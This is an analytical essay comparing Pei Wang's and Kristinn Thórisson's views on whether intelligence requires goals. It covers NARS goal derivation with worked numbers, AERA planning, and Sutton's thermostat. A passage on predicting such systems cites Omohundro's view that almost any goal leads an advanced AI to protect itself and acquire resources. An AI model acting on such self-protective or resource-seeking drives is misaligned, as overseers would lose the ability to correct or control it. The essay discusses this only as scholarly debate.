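The thermostat and the fixed chess program therefore have no intelligence under this definition, however reliably they succeed. The idle language model also seems to have none, though the reason is that its parameters have stopped changing, not that it has no task. One could object that the model still adjusts to what a user tells it during a conversation, since the definition does not specify how long an adjustment has to last.

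### Brains, behaviour, abilities and functions

According to Wang, every working definition of AI specifies some way in which a computer should resemble a human mind. He describes both the computer and the mind by their inputs, internal states and actions, and sorts definitions by what must match between the two.

| Definition by | What has to match | Wang's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Brain structure | Inputs, internal states and actions | It treats human intelligence as the only kind |
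| Behaviour | Inputs and actions | Human behaviour depends on human biology and culture |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | It does not explain why some problems need intelligence and others do not |
| Cognitive function | How a particular input leads to an action, as in planning | It splits the field into parts that do not fit together |
| Principle | How a whole history of experience leads to behaviour | None, since this is his own choice, though he concedes that many researchers doubt such a principle exists |

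Wang compares copying the brain to building a machine that flies like a bird, which is a different project from building one that flies. On behaviour, he notes that nobody would expect an extraterrestrial to pass Turing's test, and that Turing offered the test as a sufficient condition for thinking, not a necessary one. He uses learning to illustrate the trouble with separate functions. Researchers usually specify it as an algorithm that takes in training data and produces a finished model, which leaves out how people keep learning while they act.

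Definitions by capability come closest to equating intelligence with achieving goals. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined it as "the ability to solve hard problems". If hard problems are those that only a human mind can solve, each one stops counting as soon as a program solves it. If every problem counts, all software is AI. Wang adds that people do not usually call it intelligent to try every possibility in turn, even when this solves the problem perfectly.

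These arguments work well against any list of problems, but Legg and Hutter use no list, and Wang places Hutter's work alongside his own among the principles. His objections to their work are narrower. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, assumes unlimited computation, whereas every intelligence test Wang knows of has a stated or implied time limit. He also objects that their agent can change its rewards but not its environment. This is only partly fair, because each of their environments responds to everything the agent has done, though the agent cannot change the rule that determines the response.

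Wang thinks the rival definitions set different aims for research, and that progress towards one may not bring progress towards another. He does not call the rival definitions wrong.

### How NARS handles a goal

Wang's definition does not mention goals, but his own system processes them. NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is a program that draws conclusions from its experience using general rules of inference. According to *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020), all its activity consists of processing tasks. A task may be a piece of information to absorb, a question to answer, a question about how desirable something is, or a goal.

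Wang distinguishes two senses of "goal" in his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. In the narrow sense, a goal is a statement that the system tries to make true, such as "the room is warm". In the broad sense, a goal is any regularity inside a system that describes a stable state or a direction of development. Every NARS task is a goal in this broad sense.

1. Somebody outside gives NARS an original goal. In people and animals, innate drives play the same part. The system has no general way to restrict what an original goal may be.
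2. Unless a single action will achieve the goal, NARS looks for a belief about what would bring it about. From the goal Q and the belief "if P, then Q", it derives P as a candidate goal.
3. NARS does not act on P straight away, because doing so might wreck a more important goal. It first adjusts P's desire-value, a pair of numbers that summarises how far P would serve the system's goals.
4. Other goals may favour P or count against it. NARS merges their evidence into the same desire-value.
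5. If the result is high enough, NARS commits itself to P. It checks whether P is already true. If not, it carries P out when P is an action it can perform, and otherwise derives further goals from it.

*Goal and Operation*, a set of lecture notes on NARS, identifies the commitment in the last step as the point that requires a yes-or-no decision. Beliefs, desires and priorities are matters of degree.

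*Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (Wang and Hammer, 2015) explains desire-value using an imagined state D, in which all the system's goals are satisfied. The desire-value of P is the degree to which the evidence supports "if P, then D". Nobody has to specify what D contains, and NARS does not store D. D is used only so that the functions for calculating beliefs can also calculate desires.

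### Closing the window, with numbers

Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, gives the functions for a calculation of this kind. If w is the total amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ is the amount in its favour, then:

- Frequency is f = w⁺ / w, the share of the evidence that is favourable.
- Confidence is c = w / (w + k), which approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. The constant k can differ between systems and is 1 in this example.
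- Deduction, from two premises with values (f₁, c₁) and (f₂, c₂), gives f = f₁f₂ and c = f₁c₁f₂c₂.
- Revision adds up the favourable and total evidence from separate sources.
- Expectation is e = c(f − ½) + ½. It moves the frequency towards one half when there is little evidence.

Suppose someone gives a household NARS the goal "the room is warm", with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. NARS has closed the window four times, and the room warmed up three of those times. Its belief that closing the window makes the room warm therefore has a frequency of 3/4 = 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. By deduction, "close the window" gets a frequency of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 and a confidence of 1 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.54. The expectation is 0.54 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.635. If the threshold for commitment is 0.6, NARS closes the window.

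Now suppose the system also has the goal of fresh air, again with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. It has left the window open once, and the air stayed fresh, so its belief that an open window keeps the air fresh has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 1/2. Deduction gives "leave the window open" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45. This is evidence against closing the window, so it gives "close the window" a frequency of 0 and the same confidence of 0.45.

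NARS merges the two results by adding the evidence behind each, which amounts to c / (1 − c) units when k is 1. Warmth contributes 1.17 units, of which 0.88 are favourable, and fresh air contributes 0.82 units, none of them favourable. The total is 1.99 units, of which 0.88 are favourable.

| Goals considered | Frequency for closing | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
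| Fresh air | 0 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

NARS's confidence is now higher because it has more evidence, but the expectation has fallen below 0.6, so it leaves the window open. A few more cold evenings on which closing the window helped could raise the expectation above 0.6 again.

The 2010 rule for commitment also depends on plausibility, the system's estimate that it has some way to achieve the goal. This should matter little for an action the system can perform directly. More importantly, the software has not always used the plain deduction function for desires. *Class TruthFunctions*, the documentation of one implementation, lists four functions designed for desire-values and marks each "To be refined". A running NARS could therefore produce different numbers.

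Wang and Hammer contrast this procedure with decision theory and reinforcement learning, which assume that someone has already supplied a single function for valuing every state. They object that a general-purpose system has many goals with no common measure. But warmth and fresh air do have a common measure in NARS, since both count as evidence about the same imaginary D. The difference seems instead to be that NARS builds the valuation itself, gradually, from whichever goals it has considered so far.

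NARS may neglect a goal even if its desire-value is high. Each task also has a priority, which fades over time, and NARS picks tasks at random, favouring those with higher priority. Low-priority tasks still get an occasional turn and may prove useful. When a store of tasks is full, NARS removes the one with the lowest priority, whether or not the task has been achieved. The same goal may come back later.

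### Derived goals that outlive their parents

In Thórisson's example, the teacher drops her noon deadline if she gives up on the paper. In NARS, however, a derived goal can survive the loss of the goal it came from, because the system keeps no permanent link between them and processes each independently. Wang calls their eventual separation "goal alienation" in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He takes the idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described the "functional autonomy" of motives that began as means and became ends. For example, someone who took up running to lose weight may still run years after losing it.

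Wang gives two reasons for designing a system this way. Remembering where every goal came from, and checking the whole history before each step, would take more resources than a limited system has. Keeping a derived goal is also often useful after its parent goal is gone. In summer, nobody needs the household NARS to keep the room warm, but keeping the window closed may also keep out street noise. Because its knowledge is insufficient, the system cannot tell from the parent's status alone whether the derived goal is still worth pursuing.

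A derived goal can also work against a parent goal that is still active, because NARS derives it using a belief that only summarises experience. For example, closing the window might make the room so stuffy that someone props the front door open, leaving the room colder than before. The derivation was reasonable given what NARS had experienced, even though achieving the derived goal defeated the original one.

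A designer could allow only those derived goals that the system can prove consistent with its original goals. Wang accepts that this is possible but thinks it would produce a conventional computer, which does literally what its users ask and has no intelligence. He seems to overlook the options between requiring proof and keeping no record at all. In his 2010 specification, NARS already attaches to each truth-value a short record of the inputs behind it, up to a maximum length. A similar record for goals would be incomplete, but it might let the system reconsider some derived goals when the goals they came from lapse.

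When an excerpt from Wang's paper on the subject appeared online, one reader asked whether he meant that inconsistency between goals was unavoidable or desirable. In his book, Wang says it is both. It is unavoidable without complete knowledge, and it produces much that people admire, including the enjoyment of art and games for their own sake and the devotion of scientists and athletes to work they began for other reasons.

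### Predicting and educating such a system

Wang writes in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) that designers and users are responsible for an AI system's original goals, but that those goals do not dominate the effect AI has on society. Experience also shapes which goals the system derives and which of them come to matter. NARS may even handle a task it has done before differently the next time, because its memory has changed. Someone who knew the whole program and every original goal would still need to know the system's history to predict what it would pursue.

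Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, assumed in his proposals that an AI could keep "knowably stable" goals while modifying itself many times. Wang rejects this assumption because a system with insufficient knowledge cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. He agrees with the researcher Stephen Omohundro that almost any original goal will probably lead an advanced system to protect itself and acquire resources. But he points out that people also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued above everything else, and that their other goals usually restrain these. He would try to keep such goals from becoming dominant rather than prevent them from forming.

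Under Wang's definition, building an intelligent system includes educating it. In 2019 he distinguished systems whose behaviour depends entirely on their design from those that learn most of what they know, including moral knowledge, after they start running. He argued that governments should not regulate the two in the same way.

The case for education is weaker than the case against relying on original goals. Wang supports it mainly by analogy to people, but children already share most of their parents' drives. A NARS can start with any original goals, so experience that would restrain one system might encourage another. He also gives no measure of how much experience would restrain a dangerous goal.

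### Goals moved or goals removed?

A goal in NARS, in the narrow sense of the word, does not always descend from another goal, but it does descend from some task, and the first tasks come from outside. This matters because if every derived goal descends from an original one, Wang may have kept goals in his account of intelligence and only left the word out. Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021) explain in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* that a new NARS has no goals and gets its first ones while running. If nobody ever supplied one, the system could still absorb information and answer questions, and it might even produce goals. Wang and Hammer mention that an important but uncertain judgment can give rise to a question, and some questions to a goal, which leads the system to explore as if it were curious.

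In the broad sense of "goal", Wang's definition of intelligence involves goals even without the adaptation requirement, because it applies to information-processing systems. He describes the running of any information system as achieving goals by taking actions. Even absorbing a piece of information "achieves" the drawing of its implications.

The word "adaptation" brings goals back into Wang's definition. Thórisson's sand changes shape to fit its bucket, and Wang needs some way to exclude it. He describes adaptation as an attempt to meet demands with limited resources. An attempt must have an aim, and in NARS the demands are its tasks. Wang and colleagues also state an overall objective for the system, to raise a weighted sum of the degrees to which it achieves its tasks. This sounds much like a goal-based definition, but the designers use the objective as a guide, and it need not be among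 the goals that NARS reasons about.

Wang's explanation of why psychologists do not mention insufficient resources would also justify leaving goals out of a definition of intelligence. He says that a definition draws a line and names only the factors that matter most to it. Psychologists compare people with one another, and all people have limited resources. The same reasoning applies to goals when intelligent systems are compared with ordinary programs. A program that sorts a list has a goal in the broad sense, so having one cannot be what makes NARS intelligent. *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that intelligence is value-neutral, because what a system values depends on its original goals and its experience.

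This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that having a goal distinguishes intelligent systems from others, but it is less convincing about the ability to handle goals. NARS can derive a goal, weigh it against others and drop it, whereas a sorting program cannot, so this ability does distinguish them. Wang would presumably say that the ability follows from adaptation and needs no separate mention. But a system that learned from each failed prediction, under time pressure and on any subject, would seem to satisfy his definition even if it never derived a goal in the narrow sense.

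The design of NARS suggests that Wang would accept this. He specifies its logic in eight layers and describes each as giving the system a higher level of intelligence. The first seven deal with beliefs and questions, from simple categories up to events in time, and only the eighth adds goals. A NARS built with only the first seven layers would have no goals in the narrow sense, but by Wang's account it would still be intelligent, though less so than the full system.

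## Thórisson's case for goals, 2012 to 2024

Kristinn Thórisson agrees with most of Wang's account of intelligence, but he would not accept a learner that cannot manage goals. His reasons grew out of a complaint about how people build AI. In a 2012 chapter, which he summarises in *Selected Publications & Presentations* on his website, he blamed the narrowness of existing systems on "constructionist" methods, in which programmers specify a system by hand. He proposed a "constructivist" approach instead, where designers write only a small amount of starting code, called a seed, and the system manages its own growth from there.

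This approach makes goals harder to ignore, because a system that grows from a seed will meet tasks that nobody planned for and has to break them into steps itself. The designers of a hand-built system have usually worked out its goals and subgoals in advance. For example, a programmer may write a rule that a robot vacuum cleaner should recharge before its battery runs flat, so the robot does not have to discover this.

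### From sand to goals

In his 2020 commentary, Thórisson describes "adaptation" as much less specific than the rest of Wang's definition. Put in order, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. "Adaptation" covers sand taking the shape of a bucket and species changing under natural selection, and neither process is intelligent.
2. Natural selection produces many variants and keeps whatever survives. Nobody can give it an arbitrary goal.
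3. Thought applies logic to models that the thinker has built from experience, and a thinker can take on an arbitrary goal.
4. A goal fixes what counts as acceptable in a task, because it specifies the constraints on doing it.
5. An agent in the physical world never has enough knowledge, time or energy to examine every option, so it needs reasoning to discard the hopeless ones.
6. Intelligence therefore requires the ability to create sensible goals and to manage them by reasoning.

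Thórisson treats the conclusion as nearly self-evident. He writes that "there is no denying" it, and that trying to build a generally intelligent machine without this ability "seems tautological", by which he presumably means self-defeating.

Nobody can choose what natural selection favours, because survival and reproduction determine it, but people can direct other kinds of selection towards almost any goal. A pigeon breeder can keep only the birds with the largest tails. Engineers do the same with evolutionary algorithms, programs that generate many candidate designs, score them by a rule the engineer writes, and produce variations on the best. The breeder differs from the selection process because the breeder thought of the goal and could replace it. The argument therefore depends on the ability to create and compare goals, while the contrast with natural selection mostly concerns the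 ability to accept them.

Thórisson's main example of reasoning also has little to do with goals. A vendor claims that a pair of rollerblades will let the wearer pass through walls. Someone who has never seen rollerblades can dismiss the claim at once, knowing that solid objects do not pass through one another and that footwear is unlikely to change this. The example shows how reasoning spares a learner a pointless experiment, but the learner could dismiss the claim without wanting to buy rollerblades or get through a wall.

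Thórisson adds that a generally intelligent agent can explain what it does, why and how, whereas evolution cannot, because nobody can give it arbitrary goals. This reason seems doubtful. A chess program that users could tell to win, lose or force a draw would accept various goals and still explain nothing. The ability to explain one's reasons may well be a mark of general intelligence, but it does not follow from the ability to accept different goals.

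### Two extra words

Thórisson's amended definition of intelligence is "discretionarily constrained adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources". He added the first two words, which mean that the agent or somebody else can freely add constraints on how the adaptation proceeds.

He illustrates this with the task of washing dishes before noon without breaking them. The deadline rules out some slow, careful methods, and the ban on breakage rules out some fast, careless ones. Neither constraint follows from what dishes are or how people clean them, and a household robot's owner could replace both with an instruction not to wake the baby. Water in the sink conforms to the shape of the plates, but a noon deadline does not change how it behaves.

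An intelligent system must also be able to invent constraints when its goals conflict. Thórisson's example is a teacher who sets herself a noon deadline for her grading. This example supports the requirement to create goals better than the contrast with evolution does, because nobody could have given the teacher every such deadline in advance. The useful ones depend on what else she has to do that day.

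Thórisson presents all this as an endorsement of Wang. He calls Wang's definition "the most important one proposed to date" and says he wants to constrain it, not change it. He most values the condition of insufficient knowledge and resources, because it forces an agent to work out new sequences of thoughts and actions, which he calls programs. He thinks this explains the "AI effect", the habit of calling software AI while it is new and an ordinary algorithm once everyone uses it. In his view, such software was ordinary all along, because it could not create new programs. OpenAERA's *Publications*, the reading list for the system that Thórisson's group develops, lists Wang's paper and the commentary together under "Definition of AI".

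The amended definition does not use the word "goal" or make intelligence the ability to achieve goals. A robot that kept adjusting its grip but still broke the occasional plate would be adapting under a constraint, though not very successfully. Thórisson brings goals and success back in when he explains generality, which he measures by how well an agent handles variety, complexity and novelty. "Handling" includes achieving goals as well as explaining, predicting and re-creating what the agent meets.

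The idle language model comes closer to meeting the requirement Thórisson added than the one he took from Wang. If someone asks it for a sonnet without the letter e, it can accept the constraint even if it then fails to meet it, whereas a fixed chess program cannot accept an instruction to win without moving its queen. The model falls further short of Wang's requirement because its parameters no longer change with experience.

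### Drives from the designer

An agent that derives goals from other goals must be given some to start with. In 2017, Thórisson assumed that a designer gives an artificial agent its drives so that it serves its intended purpose, much as evolution gave living things drives to survive and reproduce. Thórisson and Talevi (2024) keep this assumption in *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial*. In their account, an agent's drives define its reason for existence, in the sense that a vacuum cleaner exists to keep floors clean, and all its other goals derive from them.

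Some drives concern the agent's own workings. In a 2013 paper, Thórisson, Bas Steunebrink and others argued that an agent with limited resources must have an intrinsic motivation to use them better, and that this drive leads naturally to efficiency and curiosity. Curiosity in this design therefore follows from a drive that the engineers thought necessary and built in, though it might look like a goal the machine came up with by itself.

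The 2014 paper *Bounded Seed-AGI* gave the system more freedom. The designers wanted a machine general enough to reassess what fulfilling its mission means when circumstances change. For example, a robot that normally keeps a kitchen tidy might decide after a burst pipe that drying the floor comes first. But the paper also describes the machine as improving itself within boundaries its designers impose.

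Researchers outside Thórisson's group also commonly distinguish the goals a system receives from those it produces. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) treats encoding drives and generating goals as separate problems, and notes that researchers had worked far more on achieving goals than on how and why a machine should generate them. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) distinguishes the tasks that users request from internal goals that the system generates. These internal goals typically come from criteria that developers set, such as safety, or arise as subgoals of a larger goal.

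*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) places more weight on the goals that an agent develops later. Every autonomous system has goals that a designer or "mother nature" gave it, but an agent also develops new ones while pursuing them. A capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. Some octopuses learn that hunting with others is beneficial, and may then look for fish the next time they hunt. These new goals can affect what the animal learns later, so they are more than steps that somebody else planned. They still began with a need for food that the animal did not choose.

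### Working backwards from clean dishes

Thórisson's group built AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, to grow from a seed. Its knowledge includes causal models, each describing how part of the world changes from one state to another under certain conditions. AERA makes predictions by reasoning from cause to effect, and derives subgoals by reasoning back from a desired effect to something that would cause it.

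In an invented example based on the 2024 theory, the owner of a household robot tells it at 10:15 to have the dishes clean by noon with none broken.

1. Clean dishes at noon become a goal state. A broken dish is a failure state, which Thórisson and Talevi also call a negative goal.
2. The robot has learned that half an hour of washing in hot water turns dirty dishes into clean ones. Working backwards, it needs a supply of hot water by 11:30.
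3. It has learned that the boiler heats enough water in 40 minutes. The boiler therefore has to be on by 10:50.
4. Pressing a switch turns the boiler on. The robot can do this directly, so it has reached what Thórisson and Talevi call an atomic action and need not go back any further.
5. The robot now reasons forwards to check the plan, and predicts that very hot water will crack the cold glasses. It adds the subgoal of warming them first in lukewarm water, which takes five minutes. Everything earlier in the plan moves forward by five minutes, and the boiler has to be on by 10:45.

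Thórisson's 2020 commentary left the relation between goals and constraints vague. He wrote both that goals specify constraints and that people can add constraints independently of the goal. The later theory clarifies this by treating a state to avoid, such as a breakage, as a negative goal, so handling constraints of this kind is a way of handling goals.

The robot also has to judge whether its models are reliable enough to use. Thórisson and Talevi count a chain of models as broken if the reliability of any one of them falls below a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.7. The model of the switch scores 0.98 and the model of washing 0.95, but the boiler has failed on four of the last ten mornings, so its model scores only 0.6 and the chain is broken. If the robot has also learned that the kettle heats water, with a reliability of 0.9, it can plan to use the kettle instead.

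Judging a plan by its least reliable step ignores how many steps it has. If reliability means the chance that a step works, and the steps fail independently, a plan with ten steps at 0.9 each succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time, even though every step exceeds the 0.7 minimum. NARS multiplies confidence values at each deduction, so its confidence falls as a chain of deductions grows. A robot built on the 2024 theory would need another check on long plans.

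AERA works backwards from a goal, as the General Problem Solver did in the 1950s, but it forms its models from experience, while the earlier program relied on a table that a programmer had written. In AERA's best-known demonstration, an agent called S1 watched two people discuss the recycling of cans, bottles and other objects in television-style interviews. It learned to follow and produce their speech and gestures, with a vocabulary of 100 words, without being given a grammar. According to Computer Weekly's *Icelandic researcher advocates for an overhaul of artificial intelligence*, S1 started with two pages of seed code on an ordinary desktop computer, observed for 20 hours, and wrote more than 100 pages of code that let it act as either interviewer or interviewee.

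S1 learned a lot from a small seed, which supports the constructivist method, at least on one narrow topic, but is weaker evidence about goals. Its ability to take either role in the interview suggests some flexibility, but the demonstration did not test whether it could accept an unrelated goal, weigh it against the interview and abandon one of them. In his commentary, Thórisson treats the freedom to compare and change goals as a hallmark of general intelligence, though his definition does not mention it.

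### What a message means to a robot

Thórisson and Henry Minsky, a co-founder of the company Leela AI, argue for a new kind of AI in *The Future of AI Research* (2022) by proposing ten "axioms of intelligence". They call the axioms defeasible, meaning that evidence could overturn them. In his introduction to the workshop volume containing the paper (*IWSSL*, 2022), Thórisson describes them as disprovable claims meant to draw young researchers towards problems that current methods cannot address. These problems include general-purpose control and cumulative learning, in which a system keeps adding to what it already knows.

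The abstract of the axioms paper lists causal relations, reasoning and cognitive development as necessary components of general intelligence, but not goals. Thórisson told Computer Weekly that the most important ingredients are handling novelty, managing experience autonomously and representing cause and effect, a list that also omits goals. However, the abstract also calls for systems that generate their own meaning, which is impossible without goals according to the 2024 theory.

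Gregorio Talevi's master's thesis, Talevi (2023), covers the subject and includes an account of goals. Talevi and Thórisson distinguish the meaning of words from what they call foundational meaning, the significance of something to a particular agent. If a parrot squawks that it is going to beat someone up, the listener understands the sentence but is not frightened. The words contain a threat, but their foundational meaning to the listener is only that a parrot is making an empty threat. A robber with a gun could say the same words and frighten the listener.

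Their formula for the foundational meaning of a piece of information I to an agent A is:

M(I) = Pr(I, σ, K) → G → Pl

- σ is the situation as the agent models it.
- K is the knowledge that the agent considers relevant.
- Pr is the set of predictions the agent makes from I, σ and K.
- G is the set of goals that the agent creates or updates because of those predictions.
- Pl is the set of plans it makes to achieve those goals.

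All of this happens within a short interval, the "now", because an agent can act only in the present and a late plan may be useless. Suppose the household robot learns at 10:40 that the water company will cut off the supply at 11:00. It predicts that it will have no water for the dishes, creates the goal of filling the sink before 11:00, and plans to open the tap immediately. The prediction, goal and plan together make up what the message means to the robot. The same message would mean little to a robot whose only drive is to keep the lawn short, even if it understood every word.

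Thórisson and Talevi conclude that meaning and autonomy are "two sides of the same coin". They use "autonomy" to mean the ability to act on one's own knowledge without having to "call home" to a designer or teacher. Autonomy in this sense does not include choosing one's own purpose. A vacuum cleaner that could handle every carpet, staircase and obstacle by itself would be highly autonomous, even though its purpose would still be to clean floors.

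They are less consistent about language. Early in the paper, they write that the meaning of words may not involve an agent's active goals, and the parrot example depends on this. Later they write that semantic meaning depends on foundational meaning. If so, a system with no active goals could not understand a sentence, and an idle language model would understand nothing until somebody gave it a task. The earlier, weaker claim seems more plausible, because a person can understand a railway timetable for a country they never intend to visit. Reading the timetable could itself count as something the person wants to do, but the reading may be idle, and it's hard to see how the train times would get their meaning from the desire to read them.

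Thórisson and Talevi also leave goals out of their statement of what intelligence is. They write, citing Wang, that the ability to handle novelty distinguishes intelligence from everything else. Goals enter only because, on their account, an agent handles novelty by relating what is new to its goals. Their paper is among the most recent on Thórisson's list of publications, which in May 2026 had no entries after 2024.

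### Goals of its own

Thórisson makes a good case that a general intelligence must be able to handle goals. He repeated the requirement in a 2024 interview with his own institute, IIIM (*Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?*), saying that a general machine intelligence must be good at formulating and managing "its goals and subgoals". Whether the argument shows that an intelligent system needs goals of its own depends on what "its" means in that phrase.

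The teacher's deadline is her own in the sense that nobody else set it. An AERA agent can have goals of this kind, and it will need them whenever a task is too new or too complicated for its owner to spell out. But these are derived goals. If they all derive from drives that a designer supplied, the argument shows only that an intelligent system must be able to produce new goals from the ones it starts with.

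An AERA agent with good causal models and sound reasoning, but no drive and no instructions, would do nothing, because it would have nothing from which to derive a subgoal. Thórisson's 2020 definition requires a capacity to handle constraints, and the agent seems to have that capacity, since it would start work as soon as somebody asked for clean dishes. The 2024 theory rules out such an agent by stipulation, because Thórisson and Talevi define a controller, the part of an agent that thinks, as having at least one goal, explicit or implicit.

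They argue that an intelligent agent will always be pursuing goals, if only because the world around it keeps changing. This doesn't follow, because a changing world gives an agent a reason to act only if some changes are better or worse for it, and that already assumes a goal. A weather model, for example, could revise its forecast every minute without preferring one kind of weather to another.

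A better argument starts from limited resources, the condition that Thórisson shares with Wang. An agent cannot make every possible prediction, so it needs a standard for choosing which ones are worth making, and its active goals provide one. The weather model also has to choose, because it has time to forecast the wind over only a few rooftops. But the standard might come from a user's question, or from a fixed rule such as processing the newest information first. NARS, for example, uses priorities to decide which questions and beliefs to work on, and could do so without any goals in the narrow sense. Limited resources therefore require a standard of relevance, but that standard need not be one of the system's own goals.

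One goal in the theory does not obviously come from a designer. Thórisson and Talevi say that an intelligent agent has the implicit goal of keeping its "action potential" high, which means keeping as many choices open as it can. If every intelligent agent has this goal whatever its drives, it might count as the agent's own. But open choices are useful mainly for achieving other goals, so this looks like a goal that agents derive from almost any drive. Thórisson and Talevi do not argue further that intelligent agents have this goal.

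Two of the engineers who worked on AERA with Thórisson later helped write a definition of general intelligence that assumes goals come from outside the system. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) sum up what they call a pragmatic definition as "work on command". A machine that does whatever work people command must be very good at handling goals, but it needs no purpose beyond the commands.

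Thórisson's theory also ties an agent's subgoals to its top-level goals. He and Talevi hold that any active subgoal is by definition related to the agent's mission, and that information has foundational meaning only if the agent can trace its relevance to a top-level goal. On their account, someone who took up running to lose weight and still runs years after losing it must be running for another top-level reason, such as staying healthy. Wang would say that running has become a goal in its own right. Because Wang's NARS keeps no permanent link between a derived goal and its parent, it is more likely than an agent built on Thórisson's theory to develop lasting goals that nobody gave it.

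## The 2020 exchange over Wang's definition

Wang set out his definition most fully in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2019, and the journal invited 110 experts to comment on it. *Special Issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence”* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), published in March 2020, contains the twenty resulting commentaries and a response from Wang. Several contributors had their own definitions, among them Sutton, Legg and François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Thórisson, one of the issue's three editors, contributed his amended definition.

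### What 58.6 per cent agreed with

Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis had earlier surveyed opinion on definitions of intelligence, and 58.6 per cent of their 567 respondents agreed with Wang's. The sample was not random. Lewis, in *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, asked people to send the invitation to any "homo sapiens" who might be interested, and allowed anonymous answers. Nobody knows how many people saw the survey and ignored it, or how often people forwarded it to like-minded colleagues, so the figure may not describe anyone beyond the respondents. With a random sample of 567 AI researchers, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points either way, and Wang could have claimed a majority of the field.

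Even with a perfect sample, there would be some doubt about what the respondents had agreed with. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, complains that Wang's definition can't be understood on its own. Readers need two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means, and the phrase "adapt to its environment" alone implies nothing about beliefs, actions or tasks. Respondents who had not read those pages might have agreed only that intelligent creatures cope with what they don't know. They might also have assumed that adaptation serves some goal, in which case their agreement is not evidence for leaving goals out of the definition. Respondents could also agree with both Wang and McCarthy.

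The survey is still relevant to one of Carnap's four requirements, closeness to common usage, because a definition that nearly everyone rejected would probably fail it. The survey has little bearing on whether the definition helps anyone build a machine. *Research Community Perspectives* (2025) describes a more informative kind of survey, which asked researchers about separate criteria for intelligence, such as solving specific problems in a familiar domain. The respondents agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. This mildly supports Wang's emphasis on adaptability, although people can agree that intelligence requires adaptability without thinking that it requires nothing else.

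Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, also doubts that the field should be looking for agreement. He prefers a "big tent" and the broad description of AI in a 2016 report he co-wrote, which calls AI a science and a set of technologies that are inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act but usually work quite differently. The description mentions neither goals nor adaptation. Stone accepts Wang's sentence as "a" definition but not "the" definition, and Wang's own distinction between describing a field and guiding a project leaves room for both Stone's description and Wang's definition. But Stone, unlike Wang, thinks that AI is not one thing and that governments should therefore regulate it sector by sector.

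### Sutton's thermostat

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) complained that researchers admired systems that worked mainly because of their designers' insight. He set AI systems the demanding aim of taking over responsibility for their own decisions and organisation. Yet his commentary on Wang, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, defends a definition so broad that even a thermostat has a little intelligence.

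The commentary makes the same argument as Sutton's short 2016 essay. He thinks McCarthy's definition needs little explanation except for the part about achieving goals. A person, a thermostat, a chess program and a corporation all achieve goals in various senses and to various degrees. Sutton thinks it is right that the definition draws no sharp line around true intelligence.

He then asks how anyone can tell whether a system really has a goal or only seems to, and answers that having a goal is a relation between the system and an observer. A system achieves goals, in his sense, if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". A thermostat has a goal for a homeowner, who understands it best as something that keeps the house at a steady temperature, but not for a repairer, who has to understand its parts.

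Sutton takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed the concept of the "intentional stance" from 1971 onwards. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do.

- In the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's materials and the laws of physics. In an old thermostat, cold air bends a strip of metal, the strip tips a drop of mercury, and the mercury completes a circuit that lights the furnace.
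- In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing works as its makers intended. If someone turns up the dial, the heating will come on.
- In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as an agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

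Suppose someone leaves a lit candle under a thermostat on a cold night. Someone taking the intentional stance would say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is warmer than that, and would predict that it will leave the heating off. The prediction is correct, but the design stance would have given the same result more simply. The intentional stance is much more helpful with a chess computer, because a player who could never follow its calculations can still predict that it will take an undefended queen.

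Sutton's version covers outcomes and mechanisms but leaves out beliefs. In the candle example, a homeowner who knew only the thermostat's goal would wrongly predict a warm room. To predict that the room will be cold, the homeowner must also know what information the thermostat is getting.

The account applies only where ascribing a purpose is useful, so it does not cover everything. Sutton remarked in 2001 that a rock could be said to "choose" to do nothing, but only if its purpose were to sit still. Ascribing that purpose to the rock is not useful, because we can already predict from its weight that it will sit still.

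In the same year he used a stricter test of purpose, from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water gets stuck under an upturned jar. A frog under the jar keeps the same end but varies its means, trying one thing after another until it finds a way round. By this test, the thermostat looks more like the bubble, because if the furnace breaks, it just keeps closing the same circuit. James's test depends on what the system does when something blocks its way, whereas Sutton's later definition depends on what the observer finds useful.

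Sutton has also written that all goals can be thought of as maximising the total of a single number, the reward, which arrives from outside. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Sutton adds that the word "is" in his principles can be read as "is well thought of as", so even reward is partly a way of describing a system, although an engineer can point to the number in the software.

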